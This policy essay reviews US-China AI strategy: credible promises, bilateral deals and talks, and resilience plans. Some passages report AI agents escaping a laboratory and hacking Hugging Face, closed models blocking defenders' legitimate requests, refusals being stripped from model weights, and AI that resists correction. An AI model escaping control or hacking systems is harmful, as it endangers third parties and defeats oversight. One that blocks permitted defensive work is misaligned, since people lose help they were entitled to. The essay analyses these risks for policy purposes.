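Patell and Guest analyze each kind of signal with a simple game. In their game of tied hands, the United States is on course for a decisive strategic advantage, and only its own leaders know whether they are restrained or aggressive. Restrained leaders would gain nothing from exploiting this advantage against China, while aggressive leaders would gain an amount *V*. The game has three steps.

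1. The United States attaches a penalty, *m*, to breaking its promise.
2. China sees the penalty and decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side *c* and ends the game.
3. If China has waited, the United States gets its advantage and decides whether to use it. If it tramples China, it pays *m* and China suffers a loss, *L*, that is larger than *c*. If it keeps its promise, neither side gains or loses anything.

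The earlier choices depend on whether the leaders would keep their promise at the last step. Suppose that *V* is 100, *c* is 20 and *L* is 200. If the penalty is 60, aggressive leaders would still gain 40 by breaking the promise. China would then have to guess whether the leaders were aggressive, and it would do better to attack if it thought the chance was above 10 percent, since 10 percent of 200 is 20.

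If the penalty is 110, even aggressive leaders would lose 10 by breaking the promise, so China can safely wait. Both kinds of leaders would accept this penalty at the start, because refusing it would provoke an attack. In general, *m* must be at least as large as *V*. A penalty this large reassures China without revealing American intentions, since restrained and aggressive leaders behave the same way.

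Sunk costs can't make the promise credible in this setting. Suppose the United States gives up 15 at the start to show good faith. Restrained leaders would accept that loss to avoid losing 20 in a war, but so would aggressive leaders who also expected to gain 100. Only a loss above 120 would deter aggressive leaders, and restrained leaders would refuse any loss above 20. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the state bears them whether or not it keeps its promise.

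The power shift problem makes even a large penalty unreliable. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, losing assets that were worth 110 when the United States made the promise might feel like losing 11. Aggressive leaders who stood to gain 100 by breaking the promise would then come out 89 ahead. The penalty must also be hard to escape. If the United States had an even chance of avoiding it, the penalty would have to be at least 200 to offset the gain of 100.

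Patell and Guest model changing intentions by supposing that restrained leaders turn aggressive with probability *p* before the last step. China's expected loss from waiting is then *pL*, so it waits only if *p* is at most *c*/*L*, which is 10 percent with the numbers above. Chinese leaders could easily think the chance is higher, given how much American policy can change after an election.

Patell and Guest present this as a way the tied-hands promise could fail, but the calculation applies to promises that rest on goodwill. If the penalty already exceeds what aggressive leaders would gain, it does not matter whether restrained leaders become aggressive. Changing intentions would still be a problem if a later government wanted domination more than the two sides expected when they set the penalty.

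### Removing the option

The United States could avoid the problem of setting a penalty by making itself unable to exploit a lead over China. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. The United States might build AI systems that cannot do dangerous things, such as design decisive new weapons. Or it might build systems that can do these things but refuse to do them to threaten another country's survival, even when the government orders them to.

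If China were certain that such a guarantee would hold, it would need no further reassurance. But developers can't yet make AI systems reliably refuse requests, and users often find ways around restrictions. A system without obviously dangerous abilities could also contribute to ordinary research that later leads to a decisive weapon. Blocking all such research would give up many of AI's benefits.

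To confirm that the guarantee was real, China would also need to know that the American systems it could see were safe and that the United States had no others. Ruling out a secret data center might require tracking much of the computing power in the country. Inspecting a model once would not be enough, because anyone who holds its weights can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse.

The guarantee would also have to hold when AI systems build their successors. Each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same restriction. Patell and Guest warn that this would be extremely difficult and could be dangerous. If developers could not change a system's goals, they could not correct mistakes in them, and somebody could use the same method to make bad principles permanent. A government that fears loss of control should be especially reluctant to build AI that resists correction.

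### The concrete proposals

The easiest measure would be to write respect for sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how their AI systems should behave. The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, for instance in the UN Charter. The government could require a public process for changing the specification, and an audit whenever someone removed the restriction. These rules would make the restriction somewhat harder to remove and might embarrass a government that broke them. But a government determined to violate a rival's sovereignty could train another model without the restriction, so this measure is mainly useful as a sign of present intentions.

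Limits built into AI chips would be harder to evade. Researchers have proposed *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, mechanisms that would enforce rules about what AI systems can do. In 2025 the developers thought the technology might need several more years, which may be too long. The limits also would not stop an apparently harmless system from doing research with military uses.

Institutional checks need no new technology. The United States could appoint military leaders with a record of caution about using force, or give Congress more information about secret weapons programs. The defense secretary can waive normal reporting for some of these programs and inform only a few people in Congress. Patell and Guest suggest ending such waivers for weapons derived from AI. Congress could also demand a say before any first strike. Patell and Guest define a first strike as an attack meant to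 prevent or severely limit retaliation, whether or not it uses nuclear weapons.

Laws outlast presidents, which helps guard against a change in intentions. But presidents have often found ways around Congress's power to authorize war, as with the air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. One earlier reform bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might meet neither condition. The president can also keep covert operations secret from most of Congress for long periods. Stronger checks would still be worthwhile because they would make it harder for a few officials to misuse AI at home, but Chinese leaders are unlikely to stake their country's survival on them.

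Under an *escrow* arrangement, a third party would hold something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. Money is a poor choice because the United States could wait until it got the money back and then attack. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips, which could stay in another country indefinitely while Americans used them remotely. If the United States tried to exploit its lead over China, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

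This proposal comes closest to the penalty in the game, but it has serious practical problems. The chips would have to be worth more to the United States than domination, and a powerful AI might help it build replacements. American forces could also try to take the chips back, although they would have to do so while attacking China and before the host could destroy the chips. The United States has spent years trying to keep advanced chips out of places where it cannot control their use, so placing a large share of them beyond its control would reverse much of its present policy.

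**Active shields** would be weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest take the idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, who described it in 1987. China would have to be confident that these weapons made up most of the American arsenal and that the United States could not trigger them by faking an attack. A simpler rule, such as disabling a missile whenever it entered Chinese airspace, would be easier to check.

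A purely defensive weapon can still make it safer for its owner to attack. If a shield could stop Chinese missiles, the United States could attack with its other weapons and use the shield to block China's retaliation. Sharing the shield with China would solve this problem, but China would have to believe the offer. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share a planned American missile defense with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev doubted the offer, replying that the United States would not even share milking machines.

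An **automatic degradation** system would destroy or lock important American assets if it detected an American first strike. For example, a switch might cut power to military data centers. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The sanctions returned in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognize them. A switch would not depend on other governments, but it would be more dangerous if it went wrong. An enemy could fake evidence of an American first strike to disable American forces just before attacking. If the United States could override the switch, China would have less reason to trust it.

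Patell and Guest say that escrow, active shields and automatic degradation go far beyond what governments would now accept, and that it is "far from obvious" that the United States should adopt them. They expect any single near-term measure to be inadequate, but think several together might be enough. This is plausible if the measures fail in different ways, but less convincing if the same government can reverse all of them once it no longer fears the consequences.

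### Why doubt about dominance makes reassurance easier

In the games, everybody knows that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage. In reality, Chinese leaders may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy China. Each doubt makes an attack less attractive, so there is less need for the promise.

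In the earlier example, China attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 10 percent. If China is certain that the United States will get the advantage, the promise must persuade it that American leaders are at most 10 percent likely to use the advantage. Now suppose China sees only a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so. The United States then has a 25 percent chance of getting the advantage. China would refrain from attacking even if it thought American leaders were 40 percent likely to use the advantage, because 40 percent of 25 percent is 10 percent.

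The promise may also not need to last forever. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up within a few years, they only need to believe that the United States will keep its word until then. Backing the promise by putting assets in escrow for a fixed period could therefore be useful, even though the United States would eventually get them back.

A policy that depends on China's doubts may not last, however. As AI improves, China may become more confident that the United States is close to dominance, and a promise that was once enough may no longer be. Washington might not notice until China was already preparing to attack. Patell and Guest recommend regular diplomacy partly because it would help American officials find out whether China still believed them. The signals could also cause the alarm they are supposed to prevent. For example, Beijing might take new rules for secret AI weapons as a sign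 that such weapons were about to appear.

### The case against relying on promises

Hendrycks and Khoja, who favor threats of sabotage, write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them." Patell and Guest object that this overlooks what a state could do to earn trust. But they concede that if China were sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, the measures they describe would probably not fully reassure China.

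But threats of sabotage also depend on promises. Before stopping a project because of a Chinese threat to sabotage it, American leaders would need to believe that China would leave the project alone once they stopped. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* calls this an "assurance dilemma", because making a threat of punishment more believable makes the promise to withhold it less believable. Hendrycks and Khoja's strategy therefore still requires trust, though perhaps less of it, since China could still act if the United States broke its word.

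A promise not to exploit a lead is harder to believe when it comes from the stronger side. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) asked survey participants whether China would keep contesting the American military presence even if the United States accepted a Chinese demand. Participants trusted Chinese assurances less when China was more powerful, and more when it had a reputation for restraint. If Chinese leaders reason the same way, a growing American lead will make American promises less credible unless the United States improves its own reputation for restraint.

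That reputation does not currently help the United States make such a promise credible. *AI and Grand Strategy*, published in January 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes overseas raids and threats to seize land in the first year of the second Trump administration.

Mazarr thinks the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but he would use promises as a basis for further steps. For example, the United States could visibly refrain from using new AI capabilities to subjugate others. This restraint would be better evidence of its intentions than a promise, though an aggressive government might also show restraint until its lead was secure.

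The United States could also share technology with China immediately. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, lists technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that might make peace more attractive than a preventive attack. China would not have to trust an American promise about technology it had already received. But sharing would reduce the American lead, which a promise of restraint is meant to preserve.

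## A deal between two countries

In a deal, each government limits itself in return for limits on the other, and can drop its limits if the other does. With a promise, the rival has only one government's word. The United States and China could make a deal without waiting for a worldwide treaty, because their companies build nearly all the leading models. The Trump administration also opposes worldwide rules, and in September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was already proposing a formal channel to China by then.

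The two countries could gain far more time by slowing down together than either could alone. Suppose that at full speed the United States would build superintelligence in 24 months and China, seven months behind, in 31. If only the United States halved its speed, it would need 48 months, but China would still finish in 31, so the world would gain only seven months. If both halved their speed, the United States would finish in 48 months and China in 62, so the world would gain two years and the United States would keep its lead.

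No government can control the pace of research that precisely, but the example shows why people who think alignment needs years rather than months want a deal with China.

### From a hotline to a moratorium

How much trust a deal requires depends mostly on how much a government would lose before anyone noticed the other side cheating. The table lists six possible deals, ordered roughly from least to most trust required.

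| Deal | What each state does | What it risks if the other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Answers calls in a crisis | Very little, unless it was counting on an answer |
| Notice of incidents | Warns the other when its AI causes or threatens serious harm | Reveals its own failures while the other hides similar ones |
| Shared safety findings | Exchanges methods and results from testing | Gives away knowledge that may also help build better AI |
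| Bans on particular uses | Keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions, for example | Faces an enemy with faster or forbidden weapons |
| Limits on training or recursion | Caps the size of training runs, or keeps people in charge of AI research | Loses part of its lead, or falls further behind |
| Full moratorium | Stops frontier development | May lose the race |

The order is only approximate. If neither government wants to let AI launch nuclear weapons, both would give up little by banning it, and a government might accept that ban more readily than it would share its test results. Amodei proposed a different order to the UN Security Council in September. According to Roytburg, Amodei would start with small bans, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways for governments to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system.

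A hotline works only if both sides answer it. China suspended military contacts with the United States in August 2022, and the Pentagon complained that China then refused, canceled or ignored senior-level talks. Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes a long pattern in which Beijing breaks off such contacts and later offers to resume them as a concession. According to CSIS's *Don't Blink*, Trump wants to deal with Xi Jinping directly, while Xi prefers envoys to settle matters before the leaders meet. An AI system could do a great deal of damage before the envoys had finished, so a useful hotline would probably have to connect technical staff who could act without waiting for either president.

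*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the current efforts as *confidence-building measures*. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals communicate and become more transparent to each other, which makes an unintended conflict less likely. They do not limit what either side can build. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile.

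Notices about AI could prevent a similar misunderstanding. Suppose American AI agents escaped from a laboratory, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese bank. Chinese investigators might trace the attack to the United States and conclude that Washington had ordered it. A quick warning would give them another explanation, and technical details might help them stop the agents. But a government could order an attack and then call it an accident, so China would have to judge whether the warning was honest.

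Governments also have reasons to keep quiet. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that reporting a failure can make everybody safer but hurts whoever reports it, and may show attackers where to strike. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government told the public nothing for two days, until instruments in Sweden had picked up the radiation. A dangerous failure inside an AI laboratory might leave nothing for other countries to detect. The American government would also have to rely on private companies to report their accidents before it could warn China.

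Limits on development require much more trust, because a country that cheats gains ground every month. Suppose both countries had agreed to work at half speed, and China secretly returned to full speed. If the United States found out after six months, its lead would have shrunk from seven months to four. Under a full moratorium, six months of cheating would reduce the lead to one month. The lead could shrink even more if the cheating country used the time for an intelligence recursion, since its progress might then accelerate. Either deal would depend on how quickly each side could detect a violation.

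China has less protection against cheating because it starts behind. If the United States cheated for six months, China would fall from seven months behind to ten under the half-speed deal, and to 13 under the moratorium. Even if neither country cheated, a deal would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would probably want something in return. Roytburg describes looser chip controls as one of Xi's main requests at the September summit. An American government might have to choose between keeping its chip controls and getting China to limit training.

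### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side objected to controls on AI chips. China's delegation came mainly from the part of its foreign ministry that handles North America, rather than from the agencies that usually negotiate technical questions about AI. The talks stalled. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that future delegations pair senior officials with technical experts.

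On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan quotes these words from the American account of their meeting. The wording does not specify how much an AI system may do before a person decides. An officer with five minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack would still formally control the decision, but might have no time to question the warning. Little further cooperation followed, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026).

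Trump visited Xi in Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, farm products and rare earths, but does not mention AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) does not mention it either. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on May 19 Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed Bessent's earlier remarks that the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between the two governments. Guo did not give a date or an agenda.

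The most specific written commitments come from Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026. *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026) announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

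The governments did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November they still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling it AI.

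In a speech on November 10, 2026, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The official Chinese account, the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate more, prevent security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control", but the sentence doesn't record a joint commitment.

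The next day Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But he also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which is a much weaker rule. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. No written statement from the talks contains either rule. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

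The governments have put in writing a principle about nuclear weapons, a dialogue and an incident channel. Bessent's account is the only evidence for the exchange of testing methods and the wider rule on military decisions. Lonergan notes that the September measures have no means of verification or enforcement.

### China's stated position

According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi said in the September talks that the two countries might compete over AI but could cooperate even more. He said they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He proposed that they continue their dialogue, jointly prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but he did not propose that either country slow down.

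Wang's explanation of "strategic stability" in May suggests how Beijing might respond to such a proposal. He said the two countries should keep competition "within proper limits" and respect each other's right to development. Chinese negotiators could use the first principle to support limits on AI, and the second to reject American chip controls and any limit that kept China in second place.

Some Chinese scholars have made a fuller case for talks. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the United States Should Jointly Advance AI Safety"), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that dialogue cannot end strategic competition but can help both sides manage shared risks, build technical confidence and stop competition from causing a crisis (Xiao, 2026). Xiao sees some agreement emerging among developers. The heads of American laboratories have become more open about preparing for AGI, as have Liang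 Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI. Liang and Tang both stress safety testing.

Other Chinese commentators are more suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected it to tighten its controls anyway. Washington did tighten them in November.

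It is hard to tell from these statements how much Beijing would give up. Calling for human control of AI requires no concession from China, and Roytburg notes that it lets Beijing look like the responsible party while Trump rejects guardrails. In its latest five-year plan, which Lonergan quotes, the Chinese government also calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. A government might say all of this whether it feared losing control of AI or mainly wanted better chips.

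### Whether to talk without slowing down

Some doubt that either government is ready to slow down. On the morning of the September talks, Trump wrote of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, accept that neither country is ready to slow down, but think the two still have plenty to discuss. The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises against counting the two leaders out.

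Another objection is that one side may use the talks to gather information, and some Americans openly hope to do so. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the American embassy in Beijing, values dialogue partly because it shows where Chinese AI is going and where it has failed. She also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

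Both countries can learn from such talks, and each can decide what to disclose. Some of that learning is the purpose of the talks, since a government that knows more about its rival is less likely to panic. But remarks like Chu's give Beijing a reason to send diplomats who know little about the technology. Doing so would protect Chinese secrets but make the talks less useful, and that wish for secrecy may be part of why there were few experts in Geneva.

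A follower could also use talks to gain time if the leader held back during them. So far the United States has not held back. The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said that the competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. This objection is therefore weak against the present talks. It would be more serious if Washington suspended its chip controls or paused training to keep the talks going.

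Supporters reply that the two countries can reduce some risks without slowing down. Zhang and Du say that the United States does not need to trust China or share its frontier models to benefit. Both countries want to contain a cyber incident before it spreads through third countries, shared software and global supply chains. MacCarthy and Schonander favor a modest technical exchange over anything resembling arms control. The exchange would cover cybersecurity, the use of AI to make weapons, and reliability failures. They would leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, because disputes over these could cause the talks to fail.

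This is a good answer if the main danger is an accident or a misunderstanding. It helps much less if the main danger is that developers will build superintelligence before they know how to control it. A hotline would let one government tell the other that it had lost control, but by then there might be nothing either could do. For this reason, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes a broader agenda in which the two governments would define urgent safety concerns, share research, and also explore ways to slow frontier AI development.

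Small agreements might make larger ones easier. Officials who had agreed on what counts as a dangerous incident would find it easier to decide when development should stop, and they would know whom to call. But leaders could point to the talks as proof that they were already dealing with the problem, and do nothing more. One way to judge the talks is by whether either government agrees to do something it would rather not do, and by early December 2026 neither had.

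### What a deal between two countries cannot do

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind anyone else. Another government could fund a frontier AI project, or a company could move to a country outside the deal. For now, few others could get enough advanced chips to keep up. But the longer the two countries slowed down, the more time others would have to catch up.

The two powers could press other countries to join their deal. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most countries eventually signed. Other governments might see a similar AI deal as an attempt to keep them behind. Liu warns in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that the new relationship could become a bargain made without consulting other countries. At the Security Council in September,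 Pakistan said that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan belongs to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracies.

The two countries also could not use a deal to recall open-weight models, because people around the world already have copies and neither government could reliably find them all. They could agree to stop releasing the weights of more capable models, but this would be a sacrifice for China, which uses open models to win support in the developing world.

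Defenders also rely on open models. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to use closed American models to fight the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests. They used an open Chinese model instead. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest leaving open-source policy out of the first talks, which is sensible if the aim is to get talks started. But a deal meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach would eventually have to include open-source policy.

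Finally, a new government could abandon the deal. None of the commitments made since 2024 is a treaty, so the next American president could drop them without asking Congress. A treaty would be somewhat harder to leave, but the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Xiao notes that the two governments have already gone two years without formal dialogue on AI, after the Geneva talks, a period that included the change from Biden to Trump.

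Wang said in May that the new relationship would guide the two countries "over the next three years and beyond", but Trump's term ends in January 2029. The relationship could break down before then. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) point to the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington. A temporary deal covering only the most dangerous stage of development would need to last through fewer elections than a permanent one, but the two governments would have to agree on when that stage had begun.

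## Preparing to withstand whatever the rival builds

A government that cannot get a deal and does not trust its rival's promises can still make itself harder to hurt. Nuclear strategists speak of *riding out* an attack, which means absorbing it and keeping enough forces to respond. During the Cold War, submarines and hardened missile silos let each superpower do this, so neither had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. The RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on that history to propose how the United States could get through the arrival of AGI.

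Under Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, the United States would give priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keeping as many options as possible open for later leaders, rather than to winning or slowing the race. They regard an all-out race as a serious danger to the United States, and think it is driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

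*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review posted on a blog, describes a case against sprinting to AGI. A sprint makes sense only if the United States gets there first, benefits quickly, avoids a preventive attack in the meantime, keeps its advantage and can manage the disruption at home. Each assumption may be plausible, but a strategy that needs all five is fragile. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third.

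### What the strategy would protect

Frelinger and Mueller propose two groups of measures. The first would make the *AI ecosystem* (the laboratories, data centers, suppliers and people behind American AI) more resilient. The second would counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as they develop. The table lists the main measures the review attributes to the paper and the danger each would reduce.

| Measure | What it protects against |
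|---|---|
| Hardening infrastructure | Missile strikes, sabotage and hacking |
| Redundancy | The loss of a site or supplier that everything else depends on |
| Dispersal | A few strikes that cripple the whole industry |
| Protecting staff | Assassination, intimidation or bribery of key researchers |
| A National Intelligence Center for AI | Surprise by a rival's new military use of AI |
| A Strategic AI Response Agency | A long delay between discovering a threat and countering it |
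| AI-enabled defenses and other countermeasures | Attacks that existing forces cannot stop |
| Adapting the defense industry | Having a countermeasure that no factory can produce in time |

Mueller had already discussed the first group in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, where he also included concealment, decoys and *active defenses*, which intercept an attack before it reaches its target. These measures do not depend on threats or promises. A rival deciding whether to attack can see that a data center is well protected without having to guess whether the United States would retaliate. But the United States has to pay for the protection in advance, and one unprotected weakness can make the rest of the spending nearly useless. Mueller therefore recommends that experts play the attacker to find weaknesses that are not obvious.

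Protection also discourages an attack only if the attacker has something to lose by trying. A failed missile strike could start a war, but a failed hack may waste only a few weeks of the hackers' work, so they can keep trying even if each attempt has little chance of success. Defenses against hacking therefore have to stop attacks, because they do little to discourage them. Being able to identify the attacker would help by adding a risk of retaliation, and Mueller considers that ability "unequivocally desirable".

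The second group is harder to plan because nobody knows which weapons AI will improve most. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) identify four military contests that AI could change: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. For example, a country might prepare for swarms of cheap drones and then discover that its rival had learned to find its submarines.

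A paper from OpenAI uses submarines to show how far military planning could fall behind. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. The field would then make a century's worth of progress in ten years. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deployed, the science would already be fifty years past what planners could have expected it to reach by the end of that submarine's service life.

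Fearon's essay in Kreps and colleagues is more optimistic about nuclear forces. He mentions a suggestion that countries could move missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. If a government feared that AI could hack its missiles in flight, it could program them on isolated computers and cut off contact after launch. He admits that this would be dangerous. Such changes could make a surprise attack less likely to succeed but make an accident worse. Fearon also points out that a rival needs time to turn its ideas into working weapons. That delay makes a strategy of countermeasures possible, but it helps only a government that notices the new weapon early.

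### What it would cost

The review objects that Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout a "relatively low-cost strategy" without enough support. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives some idea of the cost. It estimates that closing the gaps in American protection by 2030 would take $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses, and at least $500 billion more than current projections for AI computing. Part of the reason is that demand for computing already exceeds supply, leaving little spare capacity if an attack or power failure closes a large data center.

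These estimates suggest that the cost of resilience depends heavily on how much spare computing it includes. Guards, walls and better software are cheap by the industry's standards, while duplicate data centers are extremely expensive. The estimates are for a different program, so they do not refute Frelinger and Mueller.

Private companies own most of what the government would want to protect, and Mueller expects them to resist measures that make them less efficient. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the government to designate the whole AI sector as critical infrastructure, share threat information with companies, and fund research on protecting the sector. American Security Project also wants federal security standards for data centers. These would apply equally to competitors, so no company would fall behind the others by spending on security. The standards would still slow American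 companies somewhat relative to Chinese ones.

### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr proposes a related strategy called *Resilient Equilibrium*. Like Frelinger and Mueller, he rejects threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects. His strategy begins with the formal promise described earlier, in which the United States and China would agree not to attack each other's AI development. He also calls for better intelligence about Chinese AI and about accidents and misuse anywhere, and for enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. The most important element is resilience throughout society.

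Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden the AI industry, much as Frelinger and Mueller would. He also wants stronger cybersecurity, training for the public, better disaster recovery, and practice in keeping essential services going when computer systems fail, because he expects AI to cause a series of separate emergencies. Somebody might use AI to make a lethal pathogen or attack a power company, or an AI system might cause serious harm without anyone intending it. Few of these emergencies would begin with a deliberate act by China, so the United States could not prevent them by deterring China.

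The two strategies also make different assumptions about how AI will develop. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. A system might be brilliant at programming but make slow progress in biology, where cause and effect are harder to work out. Its discoveries would still need to be tested and manufactured, so a government would have time to respond to each new danger. Frelinger and Mueller want a strategy that is useful however AI develops, though their countermeasures also need time to work.

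The strategies also differ in how much they depend on China. The United States could carry out all the measures in the table by itself. The promises Mazarr proposes would reassure American leaders only if China made them too and the Americans believed them. He also wants each country to remain able to retaliate if attacked. Retaliation could take many forms, so an attacker could not expect to escape it by disabling one kind of weapon.

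Mazarr wants the United States to be open about its intentions while hiding parts of its AI industry, and he does not resolve the conflict between these aims. The United States could be open about its policy and still keep locations secret, but Chinese officials might doubt American assurances about research they could not find.

Others have proposed preparations on a similar or larger scale. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) compares the preparations needed with those of the early nuclear age, when the United States built bunkers, missile defenses and interstate highways and greatly increased its spending on science. RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, published in September 2026 and summarized in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), includes plans for emergencies, tools for verifying possible agreements, and help for people whose lives AI disrupts. Like Rideout, it is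 meant to preserve options while nobody knows how AI will develop, but it also aims to secure an American advantage.

Some of these preparations are for crises at home. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on 26 games about severe economic disruption from AI, in which participants worked out what a government would need if economic stability, public trust and technical control were all at risk. Economic preparation is also relevant to the rivalry, because a government dealing with mass unemployment and unrest would have less attention for a foreign threat.

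### Why resilience could calm the rivalry

A state that expects to survive coming second has less reason to cut corners to come first, and less reason to attack a rival that is ahead. Suppose again that China would lose 20 units by attacking the American AI industry and 200 under American domination. If the attack were certain to work, China would gain by attacking whenever it thought the chance of domination was above 10 percent.

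| | Attack certain to work | Attack has an even chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| **Domination would cost China 200** | Attacks above 10% | Attacks above 20% |
| **Domination would cost China 50** | Attacks above 40% | Attacks above 80% |

American defenses can move China from the left column to the right by making an attack less likely to succeed, while China's own resilience moves it from the top row to the bottom. Both make an attack less attractive, but only China's resilience makes China less afraid of what the United States might do with its AI. American resilience would similarly reduce American fear of a Chinese superintelligence, and therefore the pressure to race.

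This is awkward for a strategy that only one country adopts. If the United States protected its AI industry while China remained exposed, Chinese leaders would lose some of their power to stop the American project without becoming any safer from it. They might then race harder or attack before the defenses were ready. American leaders who wanted a calmer rivalry would have to accept, and perhaps encourage, better Chinese defenses, although these would also protect Chinese AI from American sabotage. Mazarr comes closer to accepting this, because he wants both countries to be confident that they could withstand an attempt at domination.

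The argument also assumes that fear of coming second makes leaders aggressive. The causation may partly run the other way, if people who already favor aggressive policies are quicker to believe that coming first is decisive. In that case, making second place safer would do less to change the policies they recommend.

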